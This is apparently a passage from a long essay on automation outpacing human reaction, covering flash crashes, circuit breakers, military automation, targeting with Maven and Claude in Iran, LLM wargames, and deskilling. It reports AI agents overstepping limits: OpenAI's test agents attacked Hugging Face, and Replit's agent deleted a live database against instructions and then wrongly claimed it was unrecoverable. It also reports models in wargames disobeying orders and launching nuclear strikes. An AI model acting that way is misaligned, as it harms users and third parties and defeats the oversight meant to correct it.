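The flash crash lasted minutes. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) looked for events that ended before anyone could react, and argued that markets had entered a state in which people cannot intervene in real time.

*Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, a 2012 preprint, examined share prices from several exchanges between 2006 and 2011, recorded to the millisecond. It counted a crash or spike whenever a price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8 percent in total, within 1.5 seconds. It found 18,520 of them, more than ten per trading day across the market. For comparison, a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to see that her king is in checkmate,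 and in many activities a person needs about a second to notice a signal and respond.

Finding fast events proves little by itself when the search was limited to them. Their sizes are more interesting. Price moves over longer periods roughly follow a power law, a pattern in which doubling the size of a move always makes it rarer by the same factor. The sizes of events that lasted longer than about a second fitted this pattern well. As Johnson and colleagues added shorter events, the sizes stopped fitting it, at durations of about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. They took this to be the boundary below which machines trade only with machines.

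They also offered a model to explain why an all-machine market would behave differently. Each trader in the model looks at the last *m* price moves, each up or down, and follows one of 2^(m+1) possible strategies. A program that has to act within milliseconds must be simple, so *m* is small. With *m* = 3 there are only 16 strategies, and if 1,000 programs share them, about 60 on average will use the same one and make the same trade at the same moment. Price swings then grow in proportion to the number of traders. When there are many strategies and traders act more or less independently, their trades mostly cancel out, and swings grow only with the square root of the number of traders, or about 32 for 1,000 traders.

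Other researchers have found more ordinary explanations. Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 events from four very volatile months and traced 68 percent of them to one kind of order, the intermarket sweep order. It lets a trader buy or sell at once on one exchange if he also sends orders for the best price shown on each of the others. US rules protected only that best price, so the rest of a large order could run through worse and worse prices on a single exchange even if better ones remained elsewhere. On this view, the fault lies largely in the rules and in the splitting of trade among many exchanges. But one can't tell from an order's type whether a person or a program chose to send it, and 28 percent of the events fitted neither of the two categories they defined.

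Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found that a single order accounted for the largest part of the price change in at least 60 percent of cases, which weakens the explanation that programs set each other off. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, extended this work to 2014 and 2021. They concluded that many of the events probably arise when traders cancel standing orders, leaving gaps that let the next order move the price a long way. Both people and programs can do this.

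The number of events rose from 526 in 2014 to 1,461 in 2021, in samples of 100 frequently traded shares. Of the 2021 events, 492 fell on a single day in January, and 444 of those were in American Airlines shares during a short squeeze, when investors who had bet that the price would fall rushed to buy shares back. Excluding that day, the count still rose by more than 80 percent, though only 81 shares were in both samples.

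So the speed gap isn't in question, although the theory of a separate machine ecology is doubtful. The events that Golub and colleagues studied lasted 0.4 seconds on average, too short for any trader to intervene. Most did modest harm, and the average price change was about 2.5 percent in one share. The worst could do much more harm. In March 2012, shares in the exchange operator BATS began trading at $15.25 and fell to a fraction of a cent within 1.5 seconds. The company withdrew them from trading the same day.

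### Limits set in advance

Regulators responded with limits that computers apply before or during trading. The SEC adopted the first of these, a market access rule, in November 2010, before the Knight disaster. The rule requires a broker's systems to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, fall outside sensible bounds of price or size, or look like duplicates. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year.

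Knight was subject to this rule and believed it complied. When it reviewed its controls, it had mostly listed the ones it already had, without asking what would happen if the system that sent out its orders malfunctioned. In October 2011, ten months before the disaster, one of its trading desks had lost nearly $7.5 million by quoting prices from leftover test data. Knight corrected that fault but did not look for others like it. The firm agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

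Price bands came next. Since 2013 US exchanges have refused to trade a share outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For the largest companies the band is 5 percent either way during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The bands would have prevented the trades at a penny and at $100,000. They would not have helped Knight much, because it lost money in many shares whose prices moved only a little.

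Since January 2018, European Union rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality". A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its outstanding orders on any or all of the exchanges it is connected to. It must also know which algorithm and which trader sent each order, and its monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem.

These rules act on different parts of the formula. An alert shortens detection and a kill switch shortens action. Neither shortens the decision, which was the slow part at Knight. A preset limit removes the decision, because people have made it beforehand. But how well a limit works depends on which faults people foresaw when they set it, and a kill switch cannot reverse trades that have already gone through.

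### AI agents and the time it takes to notice

Unlike a trading program, which does one kind of thing very fast, an AI agent can do many kinds of things. In the best-known incident so far, the agent's speed mattered less than how long people took to realise what it had done.

On 11 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation summarised in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The programmer Simon Willison describes OpenAI's side in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July, still unaware that its own agents were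 responsible. On 19 July it found evidence of an attack inside its own network and began to revoke the affected credentials. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke more credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that the two incidents were one. OpenAI (2026) published a statement on 21 July.

The company that ran the agents thus took nine days to connect them with the break-in, 288 times as long as Knight's entire disaster. By then the victim had ended the attack without the company's help. The formula can't give a total for the damage because a break-in has no agreed rate of damage, but it does show that making the agents slower would have helped less than finding out sooner.

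Outsiders have examined the attack more closely than the delay in recognising it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to review only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis therefore stops a week before OpenAI understood what had happened. Outsiders know about that week mainly from OpenAI's own account and the press.

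In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit when the agent deleted his live database. He had told it to make no changes without his permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin found out soon afterwards and published the exchange, but detecting the deletion faster would not have helped him. The agent had also produced a message saying that nobody could restore the data, but he recovered it from an earlier version.

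In this case the rate of damage hardly matters, because a single command caused the whole loss. Lemkin could have watched every line on his screen, ready to stop the agent, and still been too late. He got his records back because a copy existed. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones, so that an agent working on new code could no longer reach customers' data. Like the price bands, this protection works before the harm occurs and doesn't depend on anyone reacting quickly.

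### When an automatic stop is enough

When a system acts too fast for a person to stop it by hand, an automatic rule can still stop it, as the five-second pause in Chicago suggests. Such a rule works well when halting does little harm and its designers can describe the fault in advance.

A rough calculation, using an invented disaster rate and invented halt costs, shows how the two conditions combine. Any circuit breaker is worth having if the damage it prevents in a year exceeds the cost of its halts. Suppose a broker can expect one disaster like Knight's every ten years, and a breaker would catch half of them and save $450 million each time. It would prevent an average of $22.5 million of damage a year. If a needless halt costs $100,000, the broker can afford more than 200 false alarms a year. If a halt costs $30 million, even one a year is too many. If the breaker catches only one disaster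 in a hundred, because nobody could say what to look for, it prevents an average of $450,000 of damage a year, and the broker can afford only about four false alarms a year even at $100,000 each.

Stock markets meet the first condition unusually well. They close every night and every weekend, so everyone who depends on them already plans for times when they can't trade. Exchanges can also cancel mistaken trades afterwards. Few other critical operations have either advantage. Power supply has to match demand from second to second, so it can't pause as markets do, and correcting a shipping record doesn't deliver the missing goods.

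Halts can also spread. In a power grid, safety devices cut off an overloaded line within a fraction of a second. This protects the line but moves its load to others, which may then overload and be cut off too. Markets have a milder form of this problem. On 24 August 2015, US share prices dropped sharply at the opening, and the new price bands set off nearly 1,300 trading pauses that day, many of them in funds that hold baskets of shares. Repeated pauses in the funds or their shares made it much harder for traders to keep the two in line on price, as they normally do, and some funds traded far below the value of what they owned.

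Even with a well-designed pause, people must decide when to restart trading. Five seconds was enough in 2010 because nothing had happened outside the market to justify the plunge. An advisory committee that reviewed the crash thought the pause had worked well but might be too short if major news broke, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. If a war has just started, the price ought to fall, and a pause only delays the drop. The speed of the price change triggers the pause, whether the cause is a malfunction or a good reason to sell.

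That is a small example of how the second condition fails. Limits on trading are fairly easy to write, because price, order size and total position cover much of what can go wrong. They are harder to write for an agent that writes software, answers customers and pays invoices, because it can do harm in far more ways, often through actions that would be proper at another time, such as deleting a database.

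Designers can still set crude limits on an agent, such as a cap on spending or a ban on reaching systems outside a test. Such limits would cover the best-known failures so far. The deletion of Lemkin's records and the attack on Hugging Face both broke rules that existed or were obvious beforehand, but nothing enforced those rules in time. Neither case shows that agents' faults are impossible to foresee.

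Another option is to require a person to approve risky actions, but this brings back the delay that people wanted an agent to avoid. Someone who approves 1,000 actions in an eight-hour shift has less than 30 seconds for each. That may be enough time to recognise a command to delete a database, but not to work out whether a change to a payment system will cause trouble next month. A reviewer who has approved the last 900 requests is also unlikely to read the next one carefully.

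Slow faults are the hardest to catch this way because they never cross a limit. At the port, lowering the breaker's limit from 5 percent to 3 percent would catch the 4 percent weight error, but it might also stop the cranes whenever rain soaked a load of timber.

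## Does military competition push people out of the decision?

Automatic stops work in stock markets because an exchange can halt every trader at once and a pause does little harm. Nobody can halt opposing armies in the same way, and a ship may be lost if its air defence pauses for a minute. Military planners therefore have a stronger reason than brokers to let machines act alone, and fewer ways to stop them when they go wrong.

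### Seconds to stop a missile

Navies automated their missile defences early because the horizon hides low-flying missiles until they are close. A ship's radar 20 metres above the water can't detect a missile flying five metres above the sea until it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile arrives about 90 seconds later, and at three times that speed it takes about 30 seconds. In that time the crew has to notice the missile, decide that it is hostile, choose a weapon and hit it.

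The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun in service since 1980, fires at missiles in roughly the last two kilometres of their flight. A fast missile covers that distance in little more than two seconds, so the gun can search, track and fire without an order. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the frigate USS *Stark*, whose Phalanx was on standby. A lookout saw the first missile seconds before it struck, and 37 sailors died.

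People have more to do in larger systems. Aegis, which controls the missiles on many US warships, has a mode in which it fires by itself at anything that fits rules the crew has written. The crew can also turn a key that blocks all firing. As with a price band, people make most of the decision in advance, when they have time to think.

Keeping a person in the loop does not guarantee a better decision when time is short. In July 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's computers had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, while crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them.

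### The Patriot deaths of 2003

Patriot, the US Army's main defence against aircraft and ballistic missiles, killed three allied airmen during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003 a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The Patriot computer had classified the jet as a radar-seeking missile. The British inquiry found that the criteria for this classification were too broad, that the jet's friend-or-foe signal had probably failed, and that the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had covered false alarms poorly.

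On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped draft the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). The radar showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution, but the system was in automatic mode, so that order was enough to make them fire.

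The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and reported in a 2005 summary that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The Army had designed this procedure for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles in a month, while allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

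With those numbers, even a good classifier is dangerous. If it detects all nine missiles and mistakes only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it will produce about 13 alarms, about four of them for friendly aircraft. An operator who fires on every alarm will be right more than two-thirds of the time but will still shoot down about four of his own side's planes.

The board recommended giving operators more control over major actions. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the incidents for the Army, thought a veto alone would help little. A supervisor has nothing to do for days, then has a minute to overrule a machine that is nearly always right. Hawley argued that these supervisors need more expertise than people who fire weapons by hand, but the Army had assumed automation would let it train them less.

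### Flash war

Each of these failures involved one side's system and one mistaken target. Scharre worries more that the automated systems of two opposing states might react to each other and escalate before their leaders can act. He calls this "flash war", an idea he takes from the 2010 flash crash. Suppose both sides station armed drones along a disputed border. A drone on one side turns sharply, the other side's software treats the turn as an attack and fires, and the first side's software returns fire at a larger group. Both programs follow their instructions, but neither side could test them together because each keeps its software secret.

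Suppose one side in such an exchange answers each blow with one that is *a* times as large, and the other side answers with one that is *b* times as large. The exchange escalates if *a* × *b* is more than 1 and dies out if it is less than 1.

In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon accidentally drove the price of a biology textbook above $23 million. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, to be slightly cheaper, while the other's charged 1.27059 times the first seller's price. Together, these rules raised the price by about 27 percent every round. In the same way, a state could programme its forces to reply with slightly less than it received and still take part in an escalation.

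The booksellers could correct their prices when somebody noticed, and the exchanges could cancel the worst trades of 2010. In a war, losses such as a sunk ship can't be undone, and no authority can halt both sides. If only one side pauses, the other is still free to attack.

Still, physical war is slowed by limits that markets don't have. Drones run out of ammunition, ships take days to cross an ocean, and leaders can decide to accept a loss without retaliating. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large US surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike shortly before it was due. Nobody has yet observed a flash war. One seems most likely where forces are already close together, or in cyberspace, where weapons need no travel time.

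### Two states and a choice

Whether competition forces states to automate depends on how each state ranks the possible outcomes. Suppose two rivals each choose between automating a military decision and keeping people in charge of it. In the figures below, a higher number means a better outcome for the state.

| | Both keep people in charge | Only this state automates | Only its rival automates | Both automate |
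|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Trust | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

In the race, a state does better by automating, no matter what its rival does. If the rival keeps people in charge, the state gets 4 by automating and 3 by holding back. If the rival automates, the state gets 2 by automating and 1 by holding back. Both states therefore automate and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

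The trust case, known as a stag hunt, reverses only the order of the first two payoffs. A state would rather keep people in charge than gain an advantage by automating alone, perhaps because it fears its own system's mistakes. It therefore holds back if it expects its rival to do the same, but automates in self-defence if it expects its rival to automate.

How much a state must trust its rival before holding back depends on how much falling behind would hurt it. Let *p* be the probability that the rival keeps people in charge. Holding back has an average payoff of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), and automating has an average payoff of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. If falling behind would be a disaster, with a payoff of −10 instead of 1, *p* has to exceed about 92 percent. If falling behind hardly matters, with a payoff of 1.9, *p* only has to exceed about 9 percent.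 States can therefore make restraint easier by making themselves less vulnerable to a faster rival, even if they trust each other no more.

A navy wants automatic guns to defend against incoming missiles whatever its rival does, which fits the first half of the race. But two navies with these guns are not obviously worse off than two without them, because the guns shoot at missiles and don't threaten a rival that holds its fire. The main victims of their mistakes have been friendly or civilian aircraft. The guns therefore give little support to the idea of a trap in which both sides lose.

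### Perimeter and Petrov

Nuclear command is closer to the trust case. A state gains little by launching faster if its rival can still retaliate from submarines, and a false alarm could destroy both countries. But a government that fears losing its leaders and missiles in a surprise attack may see falling behind as the −10 case.

The Soviet government had this fear in the early 1980s and built a system called Perimeter, which went on duty in 1985. David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), relying partly on Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it. In Yarynich's account, leaders would first switch the system on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and it could not reach the military command, authority would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country and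 broadcast firing orders to the remaining missiles.

It is still unclear how automatic Perimeter was. Yarynich said that the officers had to make the final decision, and Hoffman reports that Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version but did not build it. Others with knowledge of Soviet weapons have described a system that could launch without human involvement. Russian officers have since said that Perimeter still exists, but outsiders can't inspect it, and Russia may have changed it.

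Yarynich thought the system made war less likely because a leader who believes retaliation is certain can wait to find out whether the first radar warning is real before firing. On this view, automating the decision to retaliate gave people more time to decide whether to launch on a warning. The argument works only if the sensors never mistake an accident for an attack while the system is switched on and the command is out of contact.

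An incident from before Perimeter existed shows the value of that extra time. On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet satellite warning centre when the computers reported one US missile launch, then four more. He had to tell his superiors within minutes whether the attack was real. Petrov reported that the alarm was false. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he knew the satellite system was new, and ground radars had detected nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the warning.

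Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and the officers above him might have doubted the report too. He later admitted that he had not been sure. But he drew on knowledge that was not built into the warning program, such as how a real first strike would look. In 1979 and 1980, when a training programme and then a faulty chip falsely indicated a Soviet attack, US officers checked other sensors and found no sign of one. In all three cases people had independent evidence and several minutes to consult it. They would have had less time if the warning had been of missiles launched from a submarine close to the coast.

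### Choosing targets in Iran

Picking targets for an air campaign has become one of the main military uses of AI, even though it rarely has to happen in seconds. The clearest recent case is the US campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. US forces used the data company Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports on one map. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), Maven classifies targets, recommends weapons and drafts strike plans. Within Maven, the language model Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications. The Pentagon has since moved to replace Claude.

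The number of targets and strikes is fairly well documented. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It also cites Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes over 38 days, about 340 a day. Two other counts agree with this rate. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) reports the Trump administration's figure of 11,000 targets by day 32, and Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites an estimate of 300 to 500 targets a day after the third week. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the 13,000 figure for the first month, which is hard to reconcile with the administration's count.

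The public figures don't include how many people reviewed the targets or how long they took. A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds, but if 100 people had reviewed them in parallel around the clock, each target could have had more than two hours of one person's time. Planners may also have chosen many of the first day's targets long before the war.

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said in an interview broadcast by Democracy Now! that 50 to 100 people spent six months planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war, while in Iran one person planned twice as many in two weeks. Working 12-hour days, that person would have had about five minutes per target. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and others may have checked the targets afterwards. Newsmax reports that Palantir and the Pentagon declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the Iran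 war.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. This leaves open how much a reviewer can do when given a ranked list, a recommended weapon and a finished legal argument. A reviewer may approve every strike and still depend on the software for nearly everything they know about each one.

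The dispute is sharpest over a Tomahawk missile strike on an elementary school in Minab on the first day of the war, which killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials. The school was less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. Central Command had used old intelligence that did not show the school, Military Times reports, citing people briefed on early findings. Former military officials blamed people for feeding Maven outdated data. More than 120 House Democrats asked whether AI had picked the target and whether a person had verified it, and nearly two weeks later they were still waiting for an official explanation.

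If the former officials are right, the strike resulted from an old human error that a fast system passed along, not from a software malfunction. The school had its own website, so a person could have found it with an hour's checking. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that automatic checks against public maps might also flag such sites for human review. Armies can be both fast and careful if they use some of the time saved for checking, but there is little public evidence that they do. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia had reduced civilian harm.

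The United States chose much of this pace. Iran had no comparable system with which to outpace American planners, and although a few minutes can matter when the target is a mobile missile launcher, most buildings do not move. The benefit of the speed is also in doubt. O'Connor reports that Iran was still striking at US forces nearly nine months after the war began. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told him that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". If he is right, the race payoffs overstate what a state gains by automating target selection alone. But a government that mistakes speed for victory will race anyway, because states act on the payoffs they believe in.

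US planners do expect a race. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, and the new text, as quoted by NDTV, anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would move people from approving each action ("in the loop") to supervising the system ("on the loop"). The doctrine adds that the speed of future war and the progress of adversaries may require completely autonomous systems, but it also warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight.

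On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered work towards an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Army plans to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery and combat vehicles by 2028. The command is still a proposal, but Vincent (2026) reported in December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that the project's leaders had set dates for the next steps.

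### Language models in wargames

No government has publicly given a language model authority over war, so researchers have used simulations to see what one might do. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models play the leaders of eight fictional nations over 14 simulated days. Each day the models chose from a list of actions that ran from negotiating a trade agreement to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. Some games began peacefully, others with an invasion or a cyberattack. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that all five models escalated, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions.

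Even a rare choice can become likely when decisions are frequent. Eight leaders who each decide once a day make 112 decisions in 14 days. If every decision carried an independent 1 percent chance of a nuclear strike, about two games in three would include at least one. The 1 percent is invented, but the calculation shows why a model's usual behaviour is a poor guide to its safety in this role.

Xu and colleagues (2025) ran 14,400 simulations with 12 newer models, including o1 and Claude 3.5. Some models disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes, and models with stronger reasoning were not safer. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games, and no model surrendered.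 GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but far more aggressive in games with a known final turn.

These results are better evidence of the models' unreliability than of how likely war is. The models had nothing to lose in the simulations, and they may have imitated the many novels and strategy papers in which crises escalate. The researchers chose the available actions and the wording of the instructions, either of which can change the outcome. Human players also escalate in games. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed on overall strategy but differed significantly in particular actions. The models barely changed their play when told that they were pacifists. An army that wanted predictable advice would have good reason to avoid these models.

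### Who wants to keep people in charge?

Commanders want control because a weapon that attacks without their direction is of little use in carrying out a plan. They also answer for the results and may be in the line of fire. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Kane and Chaudhry oppose the Pentagon's rule that it must adopt new AI models within 30 days of release, arguing that soldiers will bypass a system they don't trust.

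The main US rule, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), reflects this interest. Known as Directive 3000.09, it replaced a 2012 version and requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attack from this review. This special treatment of missile defence roughly fits the payoffs.

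The directive does not require a human in the loop, and it has never defined "appropriate", as the Arms Control Association pointed out. It also governs weapons, while Maven recommends targets for people to approve. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the government would have to change its definitions before it could treat the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews. It calls for controllable systems, defined as ones whose operation people can monitor and correct, and also orders faster deployment. The deadline passed in early September, but no new text appears to have been published by the start of December, so the 2023 version is the latest public one. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth that a hasty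 update could cause friendly fire. He added that adversaries might trick hastily fielded weapons into causing it so that allies would close their bases to US forces.

Rules also need people to apply them. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on four projects said their requirements did not match the department's guidelines for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its 10 posts. Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage.

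In Lima on 16 November 2024, the presidents of two rival powers, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement fits the trust case, since each country benefits from the other's restraint. But it is not a treaty, it has no inspections, and Russia did not join it. It also does not cover the software that selects what a president sees before making that decision. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon's plan for linking its forces through AI-assisted command networks includes nuclear command and communications.

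For other weapons, states have agreed on less. The parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 for their review conference. About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. On 21 November the parties gave government experts a two-year mandate to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

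Even with a binding treaty, each side would need a way to check that the other was complying. Under the Soviet-American treaty on medium-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to tell banned missiles from permitted ones that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI systems offer nothing comparable to measure. A drone that waits for a person's approval looks exactly like one that does not, and its owner can remove the approval step with a software update after the inspectors leave.

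## How does reliance become something a society cannot undo?

An army can take people out of a decision with one software update. Bringing them back takes longer, because they need to know the work and may have left. Two premises of the argument depend on this difference: that fallbacks decay, and that stopping eventually does more harm than the fault it would correct. Going back gets harder as people lose skills they don't use, organisations dismiss staff and scrap equipment, and other systems come to rely on the first one. Competitors also keep using their own systems, and suppliers earn money from continued use.

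### Skills that nobody practises

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why the people who supervise an automatic plant may be unable to take over from it. She wrote mainly about process industries, such as chemicals and power. She observed that designers often automate a plant because they think people are unreliable, but leave people the tasks that the designers can't work out how to automate, including taking over when the machine fails.

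An experienced operator adjusting a process by hand brings the output smoothly to its new level with few movements, while a novice overshoots, corrects and overshoots the other way. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a novice again. He also usually takes over when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than an ordinary day.

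Operators' knowledge of the plant fades too, because people learn how a process behaves mainly by controlling it and seeing the result. Even a well-practised operator needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for this, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute.

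The loss of manual skills can stay hidden for a generation. Many supervisors of automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have. A company could therefore find that its manual fallback works ten years after automating, but be wrong to rely on that result 20 years later.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impossible. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has imagined, so she also wanted operators to practise general ways of solving problems. Operators of the best automatic systems may need the most training, because they so rarely have anything to do. That training also looks the most wasteful to managers, because those systems almost never fail.

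### Evidence from colonoscopy

Hospitals are one of the few places where researchers can measure a skill before and after automation. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with those done on software-free days in the three months after.

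Before the software arrived, the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards they did so in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4 percent. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, and they had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software. The later patients were slightly younger, and more of them were men. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for age and sex, but other differences may remain, as the Stanford gastroenterologist Margaret Zhou pointed out in a review of the study. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, added that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can greatly affect how much they find. The doctors found advanced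 adenomas about as often in the later period as in the earlier one.

The doctors had 28 years of experience on average, so they are unlikely to have lost their skills in three months. They may have got used to waiting for the software to mark something. Zhou mentions an earlier experiment in which people's eyes moved less across the picture when such software was running. If a change of habit explains the fall, a few weeks without the software might reverse it.

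*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of such deskilling. A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested for it and found none. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with the software. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before that period and 27.2 percent after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Less experienced doctors did better while they had the software, and their rate afterwards was not significantly different from their starting rate.

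The two results conflict less than they seem to. The margin of error in the Norwegian trial allows for a fall among experienced doctors from 28.3 to about 23 percent. The trial also used different software and a different measure. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, a study of only six doctors, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that doctors who trained with such software did better in later examinations. Skills probably can fade after automation, but nobody yet knows how often or how fast this happens, or how quickly the skills return.

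### Unwilling or unable

People may still have a skill and refuse to use it. METR (2026) encountered this while measuring how much AI tools speed up experienced programmers. It asked 57 developers to list tasks from their own open-source projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Between 30 and 50 percent told METR they had left some tasks off the list because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

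These developers had a median of ten years' experience and could presumably still write code by hand. METR had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and thought this had probably made them choosier. The finding therefore reflects their willingness to go back to coding by hand at that rate, and higher pay or an emergency might persuade them.

METR concluded that its figures had become an unreliable guide to the effect of AI, because they left out the tasks and people that gained most from it. This is worrying because if hardly anyone works without a system, it is hard to check whether the system still does better than people would.

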